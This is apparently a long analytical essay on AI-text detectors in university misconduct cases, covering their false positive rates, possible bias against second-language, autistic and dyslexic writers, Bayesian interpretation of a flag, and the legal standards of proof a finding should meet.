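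Independent tests of GPTZero found a lower false positive rate than the company claims. Emi quotes GPTZero as claiming 1% and says that Pangram, a competitor, measured 2.01%. Jabarian and Imas found 0.71%, and the rate for the "AI" label on the admissions essays was at most 0.4%.

Turnitin's claim is harder to check. Pudasaini, Lillis and colleagues (2026) write in *Why AI-Generated Text Detection Fails* that the company reports wrongly flagging fewer than 1% of documents and fewer than 4% of sentences. Emi quotes a more exact figure of 0.51% of documents from a Turnitin white paper. At a rate of 4%, a 50-sentence essay written without AI would have two sentences flagged on average, so a few highlighted sentences don't show that a student used AI. Jabarian and Imas, Isley and colleagues, and Karr and colleagues did not test Turnitin, so their results neither support nor contradict its figures.

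Vanderbilt University considered even a 1% false positive rate too high and switched off Turnitin's detector. According to Do, Vanderbilt had run about 75,000 papers through Turnitin in a year and calculated that a 1% rate would mean about 750 false accusations. The true number would be somewhat lower, because the calculation treats all the papers as human-written.

In the United States, a company that exaggerates its detector's accuracy can face legal action. Workado advertised its detector as more than 98% accurate across all types of text from programs such as ChatGPT and Claude (Federal Register, 2025). In April 2025 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, alleged that the underlying model had learned to classify only academic writing effectively. National Law Review quotes the FTC as saying that independent testing found the detector 53% accurate (about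 the same as a coin toss) on general-purpose content.

Workado settled the case. The final order, which the law firm Frankfurt Kurnit dates to 28 August 2025, stops the company from advertising its detectors' accuracy unless, in the FTC's words, it has "competent and reliable evidence". The order does not set a maximum error rate.

A claim of 98% accuracy would be of limited use to a student even if true, because accuracy combines both kinds of error. Suppose a company tests its detector on equal numbers of human and AI texts. If all the 2% it gets wrong are human texts, the false positive rate is 4%.

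The problem of training a detector on one kind of writing and selling it for another goes beyond Workado. Pudasaini and colleagues built classifiers from measurable features of style, such as vocabulary and sentence structure. Their best classifier had an F1 score of 0.97 on a standard collection of test texts, many of them fiction. The classifiers did substantially worse on other kinds of writing, or on text from unfamiliar models. The most useful features also differed between collections, so they were not general signs of machine writing. These were research programs, and commercial products are trained on far more varied text.

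### Writers using a second language

The best-known evidence of unfairness comes from early 2023, when Liang, Yuksekgonul and colleagues ran seven detectors on 91 essays that people had written for TOEFL, a test of English as a foreign language (*GPT detectors are biased against non-native English writers*, 2023). On average, the detectors flagged 61% of these essays, compared with 5% of 88 essays by American eighth-graders, who are about 13 or 14. All seven detectors flagged the same 18 TOEFL essays, and 89 of the 91 were flagged by at least one.

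The two groups differed in age and task as well as language, so Liang and colleagues also changed the wording of the essays. When they asked ChatGPT to make the TOEFL essays' vocabulary sound more like a native speaker's, the average share flagged fell from 61% to 12%, even though a model had now edited the essays. When ChatGPT simplified the eighth-graders' vocabulary, the share flagged rose from 5% to 57%, though ChatGPT had by then chosen some of the words. The essays that all seven detectors flagged had especially low perplexity.

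A 2026 article by Do for British universities still cites the 61% figure and concludes that false positive rates are highest for students who learned English later. But Liang and colleagues described their work as a pilot study. Most of the detectors they tested relied on GPT-2, and they warned that newer ones might behave differently.

Jiang and colleagues at ETS, which runs the GRE, an admissions test for postgraduate study, built detectors for ChatGPT essays in that test. The detectors were close to 100% accurate, and the researchers found no evidence of bias against non-native English speakers. Hao (2026), in *Detecting AI-Generated Essays in Writing Assessment*, explains that detection is easier in a supervised test because everyone answers the same few questions in the same time, and the testing organisation has a large supply of essays that people certainly wrote. Its researchers can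 therefore train and test a detector on exactly the kind of writing it will judge, which a university instructor who sets a new question each term cannot do.

Isley and colleagues tested a general commercial detector and also found no evidence of a higher false positive rate for international applicants, or for those who had submitted English test scores. This is better evidence about current detectors than the 2023 result, since domestic and international applicants answered the same questions. However, the applicants were aiming for a competitive programme and probably wrote better English than many TOEFL candidates. GPTZero's high-confidence label produced only a few dozen false positives among applicants, too few to reveal a small difference between the groups.

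In 2025, GPTZero flagged at least one essay from 69.3% of international applicants and 38.6% of domestic ones. There was no similar gap before ChatGPT's release, which suggests that most of the difference reflects greater use of AI by international applicants rather than bias in the detector.

### Why the results differ so much

Park and colleagues found the widest range of error rates. On unedited texts from 2018 to 2022 by non-native writers, the 13 detectors' false positive rates ranged from 0% to 100%. The texts came from an editing company's 135,389 pairs, each with a writer's original and the human editor's version. More than a third of the pairs came from people applying for admission to a course, and most of the others were academic papers.

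Much of this range comes from the choice of threshold. Park and colleagues converted each detector's output to a score from 0 to 1 and flagged everything above 0.5, regardless of the detector. Under their formula, a detector that averages token probabilities flags any text with a perplexity below about 148. The average score was 0.98, or a perplexity of roughly 21. Almost any fluent English would have a perplexity below 148, whoever wrote it, so a rate near 100% is little evidence about non-native writers in particular.

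The rates near 0% also need some caution. Park and colleagues' printed formula for Binoculars gives a higher AI score to a higher ratio, but in the original method a low ratio indicates machine text. Unless they inverted the ratio first, Binoculars' almost perfect result is unreliable. The paper also gives two different false positive rates for some detectors over the same period, such as 88.3% in one table and 75.8% in another for the classifier RADAR.

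The comparison within each pair is more informative, because the author and content stay the same. Professional editing raised the false positive rate of Fast-DetectGPT from 25.2% to 31.6%, but lowered that of MAGE, a trained classifier, from 16.7% to 7.6%. So there is no single "non-native style" that all detectors penalise. The study included no native writers, so it can't show whether any of the detectors falsely flags non-native writers more often than native ones.

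These findings are compatible because they concern different detectors, thresholds and texts. Detectors that relied on perplexity in 2023 penalised limited vocabulary. ETS trained its detectors on essays from the test they would be checking, and commercial companies have since trained theirs on far more human writing. An accusation based on an old or free detector is open to Liang and colleagues' objection. The objection is much weaker against a high-confidence "AI" label from a current commercial product, though nobody has ruled it out for writers at every level of English.

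Writers using a second language may still face more false accusations for a different reason. They have more need to use translation or have a model polish their prose, and detectors often flag the result. Where the rules allow such help, most of these flags will fall on them.

### Autistic and dyslexic writers

People have raised similar concerns about autistic students, some of whom write in an unusually formal or repetitive way, and about dyslexic students, many of whom use software to correct their spelling and phrasing. Liang et al., Jiang et al., Isley et al., and Park et al. compared writers by language background or compared versions of a text. They did not report separate error rates for autistic or dyslexic writers, so their results provide no direct evidence on whether detectors flag either group more often.

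The argument for a higher risk is therefore indirect. If a detector penalises predictable wording, it should also penalise the writing of an autistic student who tends to repeat phrases. That is plausible for the detectors of 2023, but by the same reasoning there should have been a gap between domestic and international applicants in the later admissions essays, and the researchers found none.

Dyslexic students' risk of being flagged probably depends more on their software than on their dyslexia. Judging by Saha and colleagues' test, Pangram is unlikely to label a student's writing "AI" because the student accepted Grammarly's corrections. The risk is probably higher when software rewrites whole sentences, since the result is more like the abstracts that Gemini rewrote, most of which Pangram flagged. A university that recommends such software as a disability adjustment could end up investigating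 students for using it.

A direct test would compare autistic or dyslexic students with their classmates on the same assignments. Most current undergraduates were still at school in November 2022, so researchers would probably need new essays, written under supervision. If a detector flagged none of 300 essays by autistic students, its false positive rate for that group would probably be below 1%. But researchers would need about 2,300 essays from each group to have an 80% chance of distinguishing a rate of 2% from one of 1%.

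## What does a positive result prove about one text?

A false positive rate is the share of human-written essays that a detector flags. The biology instructor instead wants to know how likely it is that a model wrote an essay the detector has flagged. Bayes' theorem, the rule for updating a probability given new evidence, connects the two. Using it also requires knowing how likely AI authorship was before anyone checked the essay, which the detector can't measure.

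### From a flag to a probability

Suppose a university checks N essays. Call the base rate b, the sensitivity s and the false positive rate f. The detector will correctly flag about N × b × s AI-written essays and wrongly flag about N × (1 − b) × f human-written ones. Dividing the first number by the second gives the odds that a flagged essay is AI-written:

b/(1 − b) × s/f

The first fraction is the prior odds, meaning the odds before the check. The second is the likelihood ratio of a flag. So

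posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

If a model wrote 12% of the essays, the prior odds are 12 to 88, or 0.136. A positive result from a detector with 90% sensitivity and a 5% false positive rate has a likelihood ratio of 18, so the posterior odds are about 2.45 to 1. The probability that a model wrote a flagged essay is therefore 2.45 divided by 3.45, or 71%.

The table shows the probability that a flagged essay is AI-written, calculated the same way for three base rates and two false positive rates. Sensitivity is 90% throughout.

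| Base rate | False positive rate 5% (likelihood ratio 18) | False positive rate 0.5% (likelihood ratio 180) |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 15% | 65% |
| 12% | 71% | 96% |
| 56% | 96% | 99.6% |

The false positive rate matters far more here than the sensitivity. Reducing sensitivity from 90% to 45% would halve the likelihood ratio, whereas cutting the false positive rate from 5% to 0.5% would multiply it by ten. Even if a detector flagged none of 200 human essays, its false positive rate could still be 1.5%, so with 90% sensitivity we can only rely on a ratio of about 60, not an infinite one.

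The false positive rate also has to cover every kind of essay that the rules allow. Suppose half of the honest students have a model polish their prose, with permission, and the detector flags 3% of polished essays and 0.5% of the rest. Saha and colleagues found a rate of about 3% for polished peer reviews. The combined false positive rate is then 1.75%, which lowers the likelihood ratio from 180 to 51. At a base rate of 12%, the probability of a breach falls from 96% to 88%.

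### Where a base rate can come from

The 12% is a survey figure for the share of students who have used AI-generated text, but the base rate in the formula should be the share of essays that contain it. *Student Generative AI Survey 2026* (Stephenson and Armstrong, 2026) reports a poll of 1,054 full-time UK undergraduates in December 2025. Asked what they had "ever" done when preparing assessed work, 12% said they had included AI-generated text directly, up from 8% a year earlier and 3% the year before that. If each of those students had done it in one essay out of 20, the base rate would be 0.6%, and the probability that an essay flagged by the better detector in the table contains AI-generated text would be 52% instead of 96%.

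Students may also be reluctant to admit to cheating, even in a survey. The right figure depends on what a course forbids, because 25% had generated text and edited it before using it, which many courses would also forbid.

The 56% in the table has the same defect. It is the share of applicants in the 2025 admissions data with at least one essay that GPTZero labelled "AI" with high confidence. Isley and colleagues give the share of essays labelled this way as 29.4%. With a false positive rate of 5%, using 29.4% instead of 56% lowers the probability that a flagged essay is AI-generated from 96% to 88%.

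Detector companies can count submissions, which is closer to what we want. *US students lead AI writing use, Turnitin report finds* (Mitchell, 2026) reports that 19.4% of university submissions in the United States scored above 80% on Turnitin, compared with 10.2% in Australia and 9.8% in the UK. The cut-off makes a large difference. *AI usage higher among American students, finds Turnitin* (Times Higher Education, 2026) reports that half of the student work Turnitin assessed showed at least some evidence of AI writing.

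These figures are rates of flags, which include false ones and leave out the AI essays that the detector missed. If we know the error rates, we can correct for both:

base rate = (share flagged − f) / (s − f)

If sensitivity is 90%, the UK's 9.8% flag rate implies a base rate of 10.4% when the false positive rate is 0.5%. If the false positive rate is 5%, the implied base rate is only 5.6%, because nearly half of the flags are false.

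Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, applied a more elaborate version of this correction to more than five million web pages from 2019 to 2026. They used Binoculars on the English pages and a free, openly available Pangram model on all pages. They set the Pangram model's threshold to flag 1% of the human texts in a standard test collection. Among web pages from before 2022, it flagged 4.5% of the English-only ones and 28.5% of the bilingual ones. Correcting the later figures with the 1% rate would therefore have counted many human pages as AI.

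Sensitivity was also uncertain. The Pangram model caught about 90% of fully AI-generated English test texts, but only 73% when the researchers excluded a collection it had been trained on. Using the higher figure would have understated the amount of AI text by roughly a fifth. After these corrections, the researchers estimated that about 24% of pages in August 2026 contained AI-generated or AI-edited text.

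The average covers groups with very different rates. The estimate was 11.6% for pages on the web's most heavily linked sites and 27.5% for those on the least linked, so the starting odds for a page depend on which group we put it in. The starting odds for a student's essay also depend on the group chosen, which raises a question of fairness. GPTZero flagged more international than domestic applicants in 2025, probably because more of them used AI. A panel that used a separate base rate for each group would treat the same score on the same essay as stronger evidence against an international student than against a domestic one. This may be a sound way to estimate the odds, but it counts other people's behaviour against a student who can't answer for it.

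The base rate also depends on why the essay was checked. An instructor who checks only suspicious essays starts from a higher base rate than one who checks them all, though perhaps not much higher. In the experiment with admissions officers, GPTZero classified about half of all the essays as AI-written, and 68% of those the officers thought were probably AI. An officer's suspicion therefore has a likelihood ratio of about 2, which would raise a 12% base rate to 22%. An instructor who has already included the suspicion in the base rate can't then present it to a panel as further evidence.

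### More AI use does not protect honest writers

As students use AI more, a flag is more often right. It is tempting to conclude that honest students have less to fear, but their risk doesn't change. Here are the results for 10,000 essays, with a sensitivity of 90% and a false positive rate of 0.5%:

| Base rate | Human-written essays | Wrongly flagged | Correctly flagged | Chance of a flag for an honest writer |
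|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9,900 | about 50 | 90 | 1 in 200 |
| 56% | 4,400 | 22 | 5,040 | 1 in 200 |

The second row has fewer false flags only because it has fewer honest writers. A student wrongly flagged there is arguably worse off. At the lower base rate, 50 of the 140 flagged students are wrongly flagged, and a panel that knows this will listen to an explanation. At the higher rate, only 22 of more than 5,000 are, and the panel will have heard the same denial from many students who did use AI.

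### The prosecutor's fallacy

The detector wrongly flags only 0.5% of human essays, but the chance that a flagged student used AI also depends on the base rate. That chance is 65% at a base rate of 1% and 99.6% at a base rate of 56%. An instructor who concludes from the 0.5% figure alone that the chance is 99.5% commits the prosecutor's fallacy, named after prosecutors who made the same mistake with other forensic evidence. The fallacy confuses the probability that a human-written essay is flagged with the probability that a flagged essay is human-written. Its answer is almost right at the 56% base rate, but only by coincidence.

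The defence can make the opposite mistake by arguing that a flag proves nothing because the detector wrongly flags hundreds of essays every year. At a university that checks 75,000 essays a year, of which 12% are AI-written, the detector would wrongly flag 330 essays but correctly flag 8,100, so a flag is strong evidence even though it is sometimes wrong.

The instructor can easily commit the fallacy because the 98% on the screen looks like the answer to their question. Pangram's and Turnitin's percentages are the share of the text flagged as AI-written, not the probability that AI wrote it. Turnitin's percentage also covers only ordinary prose. *AI writing detection in the Similarity Report* warns that the detector is unreliable on bullet points, tables and annotated bibliographies. If half of a laboratory report consists of tables, the 98% applies only to the other half.

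GPTZero reports that its "highly confident" results have an error rate below 2%, its "moderately confident" ones about 10%, and its "uncertain" ones 14% or more. But those rates depend on the mix of texts the company tested. Schnell notes that a score calibrated on equal numbers of human and AI texts won't give correct probabilities in a class where AI essays are much rarer or more common.

If we know the mix of human and AI text for which a score was calculated, we can adjust the score for a different base rate. Suppose a score of 98% is the correct probability of AI authorship in a collection that is half human and half AI. The prior odds are 1 to 1, so the score has a likelihood ratio of 98 to 2, or 49. In a class with a base rate of 1%, the same score gives a probability of 33%, and with a base rate of 12%, it gives 87%. Instructors can rarely do this calculation because they don't know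 which mix the score assumes.

### Forty essays by one student

A student may submit dozens of pieces of work during a degree. If the false positive rate is 0.5% and the errors are independent, the chance that the detector flags at least one of 40 honest essays is

1 − 0.995⁴⁰ ≈ 18%

At a false positive rate of 5%, an honest student's chance of being flagged at least once is 87%. In a year group of 1,000 honest students, the better detector would flag about 182 at least once, about 17 at least twice, and perhaps one at least three times. If its errors were independent, the chance of it wrongly flagging three essays in a row would be one in eight million, so a panel might think that three flags in a row are close to proof.

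But the errors are probably not independent, since a student who writes formulaically tends to do so every time. Garland (2026) argues in *AI Detectors Fail Diverse Student Populations* that each student has a personal false positive rate, and that a low average can hide very high rates for some students. Garland applies the limit set by total variation to one student at a time. If the total variation distance between a student's writing and AI output is δ, then any detector that uses only the text and has sensitivity s has a false positive rate of at least s − δ for that student. With a sensitivity of 80% and a δ of 0.05, that minimum is 75%.

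Garland imagines a university where 10% of students write this much like a machine, which would make the average false positive rate at least 7.5%. These figures are only illustrations, and nobody has measured how many such students there are. If a detector really has a sensitivity of 90% and an average false positive rate of 0.5%, then at most about six students in 1,000 write this much like a machine. The low error rates of the best current detectors are therefore good evidence against Garland's scenario, at least for the kinds of writing that researchers have tested. But the detector in this example would still flag honest essays by any such students at least 85% of the time.

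In a less extreme example of clustering, 10 of the 1,000 students each have a false positive rate of 40% and the other 990 have a rate of 0.1%, so the average is still 0.5%. The detector now flags about 49 honest students during the degree, instead of 182, but it flags each of the ten high-rate students about 16 times. Once it has wrongly flagged an honest student, it has about a 32% chance of flagging that student's next essay. A second flag therefore has a likelihood ratio of about 0.9/0.32, or 2.8, though the panel may think it is 180.

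Some people do seem to be wrongly flagged more than once. Aformeziem's *Catching the wrong students* describes an autistic student whom a university penalised for AI use and later cleared. The same software had flagged an earlier piece of the student's work, which the university had also found to be human-written.

The admissions essays show little sign of clustering, however. In 2020, GPTZero labelled 1.4% of them "AI" or "Mixed". Each applicant wrote five essays, so independent errors would have affected 6.8% of applicants. The actual figure was 6.4%. If all the errors had fallen on the same few people, it would have been 1.4%. Most honest applicants seem to have faced similar odds of being flagged, though a group as small as 1% who were flagged repeatedly would hardly have changed the total. The value of a second flag as evidence probably varies between detectors, so a panel shouldn't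 assume that errors are either fully independent or fully clustered.

### When two detectors agree

An instructor who doubts one detector may try another. If each has a likelihood ratio of 180 and both flag the essay, multiplying the ratios gives 32,400, which would overwhelm almost any doubt. But multiplication is only right if the detectors make their mistakes independently. Otherwise, the second detector's ratio has to be worked out among essays that the first has already flagged:

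second ratio = share of the first detector's correct flags that the second repeats ÷ share of its false flags that the second repeats

If the second detector repeats 95% of the correct flags and 50% of the false ones, its ratio is 1.9. The two flags together then have a ratio of 342, about a hundredth of the earlier product.

The detectors of 2023 shared many of their errors. All seven in Liang and colleagues' study wrongly flagged the same 18 TOEFL essays. If their errors had been independent, the number would have been about three at most.

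Visokay and colleagues found a different pattern with two detectors that work in different ways. On 1.77 million English web pages from before 2022, Binoculars and the open Pangram model flagged 5,278 of the same pages, close to the 5,422 we would expect if their errors were independent. So for these two detectors, on web pages, multiplying the ratios would not have exaggerated the evidence.

Detectors from the same company can share some kinds of error but not others. Pangram's commercial version 4 missed 36% of the AI texts that the open model had missed, but only 4% of those that the open model had caught. Yet in a sample of 20,100 old pages, it repeated none of the open model's 1,593 false flags.

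I expect more overlap on student essays than on web pages, particularly where students are allowed to use a model to polish their writing. Two good detectors could both correctly recognise the model's wording even though the student had broken no rule. A third detector would have the same problem. A university could measure the overlap by running its second detector on old or permitted essays that the first one flags.

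A clean result from a second detector also counts as evidence. If the detectors' errors are independent and the second has 90% sensitivity, its clean result divides the odds that the text is AI-generated by about ten, so the overall likelihood ratio drops from 180 to 18. An instructor who tries five detectors and reports only the one that flagged the text leaves out most of the evidence and raises an honest student's risk of a false flag from 0.5% to about 2.5%.

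### Drafts, references and oral examinations

Turnitin's own *How should I review the AI Writing report?* calls the score "a single data point". The other data points most often suggested are drafts, the version history that a word processor saves, the essay's references and an oral examination. Each has its own likelihood ratio, which the panel can combine with the flag's in the same way, as long as it doesn't count the same information twice.

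Suppose 80% of honest students could produce a version history that shows the essay growing over several days, and 20% of those who had a model write it could produce a convincing imitation, perhaps by retyping the text in stages. A good history would then multiply the odds of AI authorship by 0.2/0.8, or 1/4, and a missing one would multiply them by 0.8/0.2, or 4. But if nobody had told students to keep their drafts, perhaps only half of the honest ones could produce a good history, and a missing one would multiply the odds by only 0.8/0.5, or 1.6. A university that wants to use this evidence should ask for it before students start writing.

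References to articles that don't exist are a different kind of clue, because anyone can check them. Language models sometimes invent plausible titles, while a person working alone has little reason to. But a student may have garbled a real citation, copied a bad one from somebody else's bibliography, or used a chatbot only to find sources. An invented reference is therefore better evidence that a model was involved somewhere than that it wrote the prose. Genuine references do little to clear a student, since a model with web search can supply those too.

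An oral examination has an advantage over any analysis of the finished essay because the examiner can base each question on the last answer. Schnell suggests asking why the student chose an example, where a quotation came from, or how the argument would change under a new assumption. But the answers show whether the student understands the essay, which isn't quite the same as having written it. Someone who submitted a model's essay can study it beforehand, and an honest student may do badly because of nerves, limited spoken English or an unfamiliar format.

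Examiners can also misunderstand what they hear. In another case that Aformeziem describes, a student writing in a second language told a panel about looking up synonyms on Google. The panel treated this as a confession to paraphrasing with AI.

Suppose the student produces a good version history and also explains the essay well. If 85% of honest students and 50% of those who submitted AI text could explain it that well, the explanation has a likelihood ratio of 0.59. With a base rate of 12% and a detector with a 5% false positive rate, the two pieces of evidence together lower the probability of AI authorship from 71% to 27%. With the better detector, the probability falls only from 96% to 78%. Even these reductions may be too large, because a student who fakes a history will probably prepare for questions too.

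The ratios for the history and the explanation are invented. Researchers have tested detectors on millions of texts, but they have rarely measured how often honest students lack drafts or fail an oral examination, so a panel has to estimate the weight of that evidence itself.

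## How much proof should an accusation require?

Suppose a panel has heard all the evidence and thinks there is a 78% chance that a student submitted AI-written text. Whether it should find against the student depends on how much harm each possible mistake would do.

### Weighing the two mistakes

Let p be the probability that the student broke the rule, and let a false finding be k times as costly as a missed case. If a missed case costs 1, finding against the student has an expected cost of (1 − p) × k, because the student is innocent with probability 1 − p. Dropping the case has an expected cost of p. The panel should therefore find against the student only if p is greater than (1 − p) × k, which rearranges to

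p > k/(k + 1)

Legal scholars have derived standards of proof in this way since the late 1960s, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Legal Probabilism* (2021).

If the two mistakes are equally bad, k is 1 and the panel needs more than 50%, so 78% is enough. The English jurist William Blackstone wrote in the 1760s that "it is better that ten guilty persons escape than that one innocent suffer". If we read that as k = 10, the threshold is 10/11, or 91%, and the panel should drop the case. With k = 100, the threshold is 99%.

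The posterior odds have to exceed k, so the evidence needs a likelihood ratio greater than k divided by the prior odds. At a base rate of 12%, the prior odds are 0.136. Blackstone's ratio (k = 10) then requires a likelihood ratio of about 73, and k = 100 requires about 733. A flag from a detector with 90% sensitivity and a 0.5% false positive rate has a likelihood ratio of 180, which is enough for k = 10 but not for k = 100. After a test with no false positives on 200 human essays, we can rely on a ratio of only about 60, which is too low even for k = 10.

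Setting k at 10 does not produce ten missed cases for every false finding. Suppose the detector with the ratio of 180 checks 10,000 essays, 12% of them AI-written. Each flag is 96% likely to be right, so a panel with k = 10 acts on every flag. It wrongly finds against 44 students and misses 120 who used AI, which is fewer than three missed cases for each false finding.

People can estimate k by working backwards from how sure they would want to be before finding someone guilty, though they can't measure it as researchers measure a false positive rate. Shaviro, in *Statistical Probability Evidence and the Appearance of Justice*, gives the example of someone who regrets a false conviction 19 times as much as a false acquittal and so requires 95% certainty. A university's k should depend on the penalty, since wrongly expelling a student does far more harm than wrongly deducting five marks. Scholars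 disagree about whether a standard of proof should vary with the penalty. A fixed standard is easier to explain and harder to manipulate, but it requires no more proof for an expulsion than for a warning.

### Capping false positives

*Artificial Writing and Automated Detection*, by Jabarian and Imas, suggests a "policy cap" on false positives. Once each detector's threshold meets the cap, an institution can choose the detector that misses the least AI text. With a cap of 0.5%, Pangram missed at most 0.4% of each model's text, and Originality.ai missed between 0.8% and 23%. GPTZero's false positive rate barely changed with the threshold, so it could meet that cap only by flagging nothing. With a cap of 1%, it missed no more than 3%.

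A cap on the false positive rate can be set without knowing the base rate. It limits the risk to each honest writer on average, but it doesn't determine what share of accusations are wrong. The table assumes 90% sensitivity and compares a fixed cap of 0.5% with the cap that would make a flag 91% likely to be right.

| Base rate | Accusations that are wrong with a 0.5% cap | Cap needed for a 91% probability |
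|---|---|---|
| 1% | 35% | 0.09% |
| 12% | 4% | 1.2% |
| 56% | 0.4% | 11% |

The last row also shows a weakness in the cost rule. When most essays are AI-written, a detector could flag one honest essay in nine and still satisfy Blackstone's ratio, because the correct flags would greatly outnumber the false ones. Honest students would reasonably object, so a university needs a cap on how often its checks flag honest work and a separate probability threshold for finding against anyone.

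Permitted editing also makes a cap harder to set. *Watermark in the Classroom* (2025) points out that if a professor permits AI grammar correction, a fixed threshold designed for purely human text will flag more rule-following students than intended. Jabarian and Imas suggest that a strict cap would protect students who use tools such as Grammarly. That may hold for light corrections, but Karr and colleagues found that raising Pangram's threshold hardly reduced the share of heavily polished abstracts it flagged. The university should include text with permitted edits in the sample it uses to set the cap.

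### The ordinary standards of proof

Courts rarely attach numbers to their standards of proof, and some refuse to define "reasonable doubt". Legal probabilists, who apply probability theory to legal proof, have suggested rough numerical equivalents. The table adds the value of k that each one implies and the likelihood ratio it requires at a base rate of 12%.

| Standard | Probability | Implied k | Likelihood ratio needed |
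|---|---|---|---|
| Balance of probabilities | over 50% | 1 | 7 |
| Clear and convincing evidence | about 75–80% | 3–4 | 22–29 |
| Beyond reasonable doubt | about 90–95% | 9–19 | 66–139 |

American courts require "clear and convincing evidence" for some especially serious civil decisions, such as committing someone to a psychiatric hospital indefinitely or ending a parent's rights.

Most universities use the balance of probabilities, which treats a false finding as no worse than a missed case. That weighting is hard to defend when the penalty is expulsion, and universities have usually adopted the standard for other reasons. The University of Alberta's *Proving Academic Misconduct* explains that the university can't compel evidence or witnesses, and that its penalties affect only a student's status there. Cambridge required proof beyond reasonable doubt until its governing bodies proposed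 the lower standard in the Cambridge University Reporter's *Joint Report of the Council and the General Board* (2019). Many supporters of the change wanted to encourage students to report sexual misconduct, but the proposal covered every kind of student case, including plagiarism.

English law makes the balance of probabilities somewhat stricter for serious allegations. The University of Cambridge's *Standard of proof of the University's disciplinary proceedings* quotes a 1996 judgment: "The more improbable the event, the stronger must be the evidence". The judge reasoned that serious wrongdoing is usually rarer than minor wrongdoing. In Bayesian terms, serious allegations usually start with lower prior odds, but the threshold stays at 50%. This protects a student accused of something rare, but gives little protection to one accused of using AI on a course where AI use is common, however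 severe the penalty.

Bassett, Bradshaw and colleagues (2026), in *Heads we win, tails you lose*, argue that detector scores can never meet the balance of probabilities because nobody knows the base rate, the share of papers that are AI-generated, but their own example suggests that a rough estimate can be enough. For a detector with 90% sensitivity and a 1% false positive rate, they calculate that a flag is 47.6% likely to be right if the base rate is 1%, 90.9% if it is 10%, and 97.5% if it is 30%. A flag from this detector is more likely right than wrong if the base rate is above 1.1%, so a panel only needs good reason to think that it is. The base rate may be lower, since the student survey is compatible with one of 0.6%.

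Bassett and colleagues also argue that no combination of detector results, stylistic signs, missing drafts and pressured confessions could be enough. But two independent pieces of evidence, each with a likelihood ratio of only 5, would raise the probability of AI use from a 12% base rate to 77%. Their argument is stronger when the evidence isn't independent. An instructor who sees a flag and then searches the essay for "AI phrases" will often find some, because people use those phrases too.

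They also suggest that a university can avoid the problem when a submission contains invented references. Submitting these is misconduct whether a person or an AI invented them, so the university can allege it without proving AI use.

Universities disagree about how much weight to give a detector score. The University of Sydney's *False flags and broken trust* tells staff that their instincts and detector scores alone are not credible evidence. Falmouth University's *Academic Misconduct Procedure* (2026) lists reports from detection software among the evidence an assessor may submit, although the term could also cover plagiarism checks. These positions are compatible if a score can contribute to a case but can't be the only evidence. The Times Higher Education's *Students win plagiarism appeals over generative AI detection tool* (2025) reports that the ombudsman for England and Wales has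 criticised universities for relying too heavily on detectors.

### How much procedure a flag requires

A standard of proof doesn't settle how much chance the student should have to respond. A widely used American test comes from the U.S. Supreme Court's *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976), a case about a man whose disability benefits the government had stopped without a hearing. The court weighed three factors:

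- the private interest at stake
- the risk of a wrong decision under the existing procedure, and how much extra safeguards would reduce it
- the government's interest, including the cost and effort of those safeguards.

The court decided that the government didn't have to hold a hearing before it stopped the payments. Disability benefits did not depend on financial need, so losing them was likely to cause less hardship than losing welfare. The decision to stop benefits usually rested on routine reports by medical specialists, and the claimant could read the evidence and answer it in writing. He could also have a full hearing later and receive back payments if he won.

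A student accused of using AI has less at stake than a disabled claimant who may lose benefits if the penalty is a few marks, but perhaps more if it is expulsion. Nobody can give a student back a lost term the way the government can repay lost benefits, which is a reason to hold any hearing before imposing a serious penalty.

A flag differs most from a medical report in its risk of error. A specialist can explain a diagnosis and another doctor can examine the same patient, but a percentage gives the student little to respond to. An extra safeguard could therefore be valuable. If, as assumed earlier, 80% of honest students and 20% of those who used AI could produce a convincing version history, a panel that cleared everyone who produced one would save 35 of the 44 wrongly flagged students and let off 216 of the 1,080 correctly flagged ones. That is about six missed cases for each honest student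 saved, which is worthwhile if k is 10 but not if k is 1.

The third factor rules out a full hearing for every flag, since this detector would flag more than 1,100 of 10,000 essays. But sending the student the report and asking for a reply takes little effort, so a sensible procedure would do that for every flag and reserve hearings for disputed cases with serious penalties.

### The gatecrasher and the Blue Bus

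Many philosophers deny that a high probability is enough for a finding. In a case devised by L. Jonathan Cohen, 1,000 people attend a rodeo but only 499 have paid. There are no tickets or witnesses. Any spectator is 50.1% likely to be a gatecrasher, so on the balance of probabilities the organisers could win a lawsuit against every spectator, including the 499 who paid.

In Laurence Tribe's Blue Bus case, a bus hits a colour-blind woman in a town where the Blue Bus company owns 80% of the buses. That percentage is her only evidence against the company, and most people feel it shouldn't be enough for her to win. Requiring a higher probability wouldn't solve the problem. If 99 of 100 prisoners killed a guard and nobody knows which one was innocent, each prisoner is 99% likely to be guilty, but few people would convict one picked at random.

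One explanation is that a finding needs evidence tied to the individual, such as a witness or a fingerprint. The rodeo figures would be the same whether or not a particular spectator had paid. A court that relied on them would give people no reason to pay, since those who did would be just as likely to lose. Another explanation is that the evidence is suspiciously thin, and a court should expect whoever brings a case to look for more. That fits the Blue Bus case, where the woman might have investigated further, but not the prison case, where no further evidence exists.

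Some legal probabilists reply that all evidence relies on generalisations. We believe a witness partly because similar witnesses are usually right, and research has found that eyewitnesses are often unreliable. Rejecting the bus statistics also means deciding for the company, which will be wrong 80% of the time. Shaviro argues that if 80% is the only reasonable estimate, concern about injustice favours the injured woman. Hunt and Mostyn (2022) defend probability in court more narrowly, arguing that it helps keep findings of fact consistent, but they do not claim that good fact-finding requires a calculation.

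### Is a detector score evidence about the individual?

Accusing a student because 56% of the class used AI would be just like suing someone at the rodeo because most of the crowd hadn't paid. A detector score is different because it depends on the words the student submitted. If the student had written the essay alone, a good detector would very probably not have flagged it. Students who do their own work therefore greatly reduce their risk of being accused, whereas paying for the rodeo did not reduce anyone's risk of being sued.

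For students like those Garland describes, whose natural style closely resembles machine text, the score may be little better as evidence than the rodeo figures. The detector would probably flag them whether or not they used a model, and both they and the panel may be unaware of this.

The probability that a flagged student used AI also depends on the base rate, and therefore on what other students did. A panel could limit this effect by asking whether it would still find against the student if AI use were much less common on the course. A panel that did this would sometimes clear a student who probably did use AI, but it would never find against someone mainly because of what their classmates did.

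The closest legal comparison is a "cold hit", in which police identify a suspect only by searching a DNA database. Some American appeals courts have accepted such a match as enough to convict without other evidence. But the chance that an unrelated person matches may be one in 100 million or less, so searching a million innocent people would produce a false match about once in 100 searches. A detector with a 0.5% false positive rate would wrongly flag 50 out of 10,000 honest essays, so the courts' acceptance of cold hits does little to justify acting on a detector's flag alone.

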